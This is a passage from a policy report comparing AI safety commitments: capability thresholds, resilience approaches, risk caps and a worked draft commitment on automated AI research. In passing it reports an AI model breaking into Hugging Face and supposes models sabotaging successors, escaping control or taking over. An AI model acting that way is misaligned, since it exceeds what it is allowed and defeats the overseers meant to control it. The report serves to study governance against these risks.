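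OpenAI's Critical line for cybersecurity stayed in place long enough to be tested, but it proved ambiguous. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had a lot to explain if this didn't count as Critical. It also raised the possibility that the line required something more severe, such as deep control of a computer's operating system. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A line isn't much use as a trigger if informed people can't agree, even after a break-in, whether a model has crossed it.

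The imagined 2020 rule has the opposite defect. It would probably have stopped development at the first crude agents, years before agents could do serious harm. It would also have had no practical end date, because researchers still don't agree on the right protections. Someone who expects the safety problem to take decades to solve may accept that, but anyone who gives much weight to the downsides of delay that Carlsmith describes probably won't.

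### Building resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, think capability thresholds are the wrong tool. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish capability, which is a property of a model, from power, which depends on what people connect the model to and let it do. On this view, no level of capability brings sudden effects by itself, because businesses still have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

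Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions on models stop misuse. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a phishing attack. The attacker may ask a model only for a persuasive email, as a marketing department would. The model can't see the rest of the plan, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker would also block honest users. Email scanners and secure browsers work regardless of which tool was used to write the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise concentrate on screening orders for dangerous materials.

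Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), adds that rivals can match the best models within months. Restrictions that gain only a few months must therefore keep getting harsher to work, and one cheaper training method could defeat them. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking. When the danger is that a company's own model escapes control, the company's voluntary threshold meets only the first of these criteria, so the objection is weaker against it than against a licensing law meant to stop misuse.

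AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI developers themselves face almost no delay in adopting AI. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals were still slow to install approved prediction tools. An AI company can use its newest model to help build the next one without the kind of approval a hospital requires. Progress without sudden jumps is no protection either if it is fast enough.

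The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, supports independent audits and government tracking of AI progress, and warns that a secret, rapid gain in capabilities could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and have said that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled doesn't establish that recursive self-improvement has been achieved, but it makes automated research a sensible place for a trigger, even by much of Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning.

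Resilience and thresholds can also support each other. Suppose better defences mean that a model must be f times as capable to do the same damage. If capability doubles every d months, models will take d × log₂ f months longer to reach that level. With a seven-month doubling time, that is seven months if f is 2 and 14 months if f is 4. A threshold, in turn, can delay a model while hospitals and power companies strengthen their systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have a poor record of paying for such work, so the delay might be wasted.

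### Capping the risk itself

A commitment could also replace the capability trigger with a cap on estimated existential risk, as AI Futures suggested. AI Futures bases its figure of 1 per cent per company per month on a worked example. In that example, the step from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies, that is about 2.5 per cent per company per month. AI Futures supposes that regulation could lower the total risk to 40 per cent, or just under 1 per cent per company per month, without losing the lead to China. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

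Under a cap on measured risk, a company could lower its risk by switching to an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to understand. If the company caught a model sabotaging its successor, the cap would give it a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a limit on research computing would only slow the work. AI Futures thinks a risk cap would also save more of the delay for the late, dangerous stages.

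However, a monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk. If the same transition took 30 months and each of the three companies used its full 1 per cent, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent, compared with 42 per cent over 18 months. A cap on total risk would avoid this, but a government would have to decide how to divide the allowance among companies and years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that there are neither past cases nor a precise model from which to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can differ by orders of magnitude. If one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.01 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the ordinary average is 5 per cent, five times the cap, but the geometric mean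 is 0.32 per cent, well below it. Whether the company had to stop would depend on which average was used.

AI Futures accepts much of this. It would begin with limits that are easier to check. It notes that METR's existing risk report does not contain the numerical estimates a cap would need. For now, outside assessors are probably more useful for judging whether a company may lift a restriction than for producing the number that triggers one.

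### An illustrative commitment

Automated AI research is a good subject for a draft commitment because the existing thresholds differ so much. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met by five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several months". If that means six months, a company would make 30 months of ordinary progress before meeting the threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* puts the figure at about three years. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of progress and had no outside evaluator for this category when it released GPT-5.5. It proposes halting once models can complete tasks that take people two months, with a 50% success rate. That would be easier to check, but a model that can do long tasks doesn't necessarily make research much faster.

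*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more direct measure. It asks which would reduce a laboratory's output more, losing its AI agents or laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If AI makes each person k times as productive, losing it divides the effective workforce by k, while the layoffs divide it by 2, so the threshold is k = 2. The comparison was intended for communication, not as a trigger, but a company could estimate k by having randomly chosen teams work without AI for two weeks.

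To connect k with the pace of progress, suppose that computing power and better software each supply half of normal progress. AI speeds up only the software half, in proportion to the square root of effective labour, as in Cotra's estimate. The pace is then ½ + ½√k, which doubles when k reaches 9. Suppose also that k doubles every six months, safeguards take six months to build, and tests happen every three months. The margin formula then gives an early line of 9 × 2^(−9/6), or about 3.2, which corresponds to a pace of about 1.4 times normal.

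Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. With a lag of 27 months, the same formula gives a k of 0.4, which is below the k of 1 for a company that gets no help from AI. No trigger can give enough warning for work that slow, so the work has to begin when the company signs the commitment.

The draft below was written for this report, and no company has adopted it. Its numbers are illustrative, and someone with a different view of the risks would choose different ones.

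| Clause | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Indicators | Each quarter, the measurer publishes s, the company's current pace of progress on a combined capability index relative to 2024, and k, measured with the company's strongest model. The trigger figure r is the larger of s and ½ + ½√k. |
| Uncertainty | The measurer sets s and k so that, in its judgement, each has a 25 per cent chance of being too low. |
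| Early line | At r = 1.4, the company informs its government within 14 days and completes monitoring of all AI research within six months. Work on security against states starts at signing. |
| Graded response | Research to improve capabilities may use 60 per cent of computing power while r is below 1.4. From there the cap is 60 − 75 × (r − 1.4), down to 15 per cent at r = 2. |
| Full line | At r = 2, the company may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research. |
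| Off-trigger | The cap loosens by at most 10 points a quarter as r falls. The nine-month rule ends when four of five outside reviewers accept a safety argument, judged by a standard they published beforehand. |
| Missing data | If either figure is missing, r counts as its last value plus 0.2, and the cap can't loosen. After two missing quarters, r counts as at least 2. |
| Measurer | An industry fund pays an outside body, chosen by lot from a qualified list, for a two-year term. The company can't withdraw its access or redact s, k or r. |
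| Override | The board and an independent trust may suspend the cap for one quarter if the measurer confirms that a rival has a comparable model without similar limits. They publish the decision first, and the company pays 10 per cent of that quarter's revenue to outside safety research. Weakening the text takes 180 days' notice. |

The uncertainty clause is based on the assumption that a missing restriction does three times as much harm as a needless one. Someone who thinks the ratio is 100 to 1 would accept only about a 1 per cent chance of underestimating capability. With measurements as rough as METR's, that standard would keep almost any leading company at the full line permanently. People who disagree about the draft would probably disagree most about this ratio.

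The outside reviewers apply a standard that is easier to meet than the universal agreement the retroactive rule requires. Anthropic also thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. The reviewers could still make the standard impossible to meet, or approve a weak argument under pressure, but because four votes out of five are enough, one holdout can't keep the restriction in place forever.

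### Seven quarters at an invented company

The figures below are for a hypothetical developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter. The last column is the cap on capabilities research after each quarterly test.

| Quarter | Strongest model | s | k | r | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.29 | 60% |
| 2 | B | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.50 | 52.5% |
| 3 | B | 1.3 | Missing | 1.70 | 37.5% |
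| 4 | C | 1.6 | 12 | 2.23 | 15% |
| 5 | C | 1.3 | 12 | 2.23 | 15% |
| 6 | C | 1.9 | 12 | 2.23 | Suspended |
| 7 | D | 1.3 | 3 | 1.37 | 25% |

The commitment is triggered wrongly in the second quarter, because progress sped up when the company opened a large data centre, while AI's contribution to research barely changed. A botched trial then leaves k missing, so the cap tightens again even though the measured pace has already fallen. As a result, the company loses up to 22.5 points of its research computing.

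A rule that required both indicators to rise would have avoided this, but it would have done worse in the fourth quarter. Model C makes staff 12 times as productive, but the pace of progress responds more slowly and is still only 1.6. Using the smaller figure would have set the cap at 45 per cent instead of 15.

The draft is also late for model C. The company finishes the model a week after the third test and uses it for AI research for 12 weeks before the next test. The early line was meant to give nine months' warning, but k rose from about 2.6 to 12 in one step, as much as it was expected to grow in 13 months. Luckily, the false alarm had already started the six months of work on monitoring. Testing every new model before anyone uses it for research would close the 12-week gap but delay each model by perhaps two weeks.

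In the fifth quarter the pace drops to 1.3 because the restrictions are working. A rule based on pace alone would start to lift them, but here k keeps the cap in place because the trial still uses model C.

A rival then releases a comparable model without similar limits, and the company suspends its cap. The $1 billion charge doesn't deter it, because it expects to gain $3 billion, but the public at least learns the reason for the suspension and its date. A charge above 30 per cent of revenue would have deterred the company, but it might also deter an override that made the world safer.

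Paying every quarter is expensive, so the company next moves model C and its best researchers to an affiliate that never signed. The measurer can now test only the weaker model D, so the cap begins to loosen even though the research continues at the affiliate. A better draft would cover affiliates and any firm from which the company buys research. Auditors might notice computing contracts moving to the affiliate, and employees almost certainly would. But no clause in a voluntary commitment can bind researchers who resign and start their own company.
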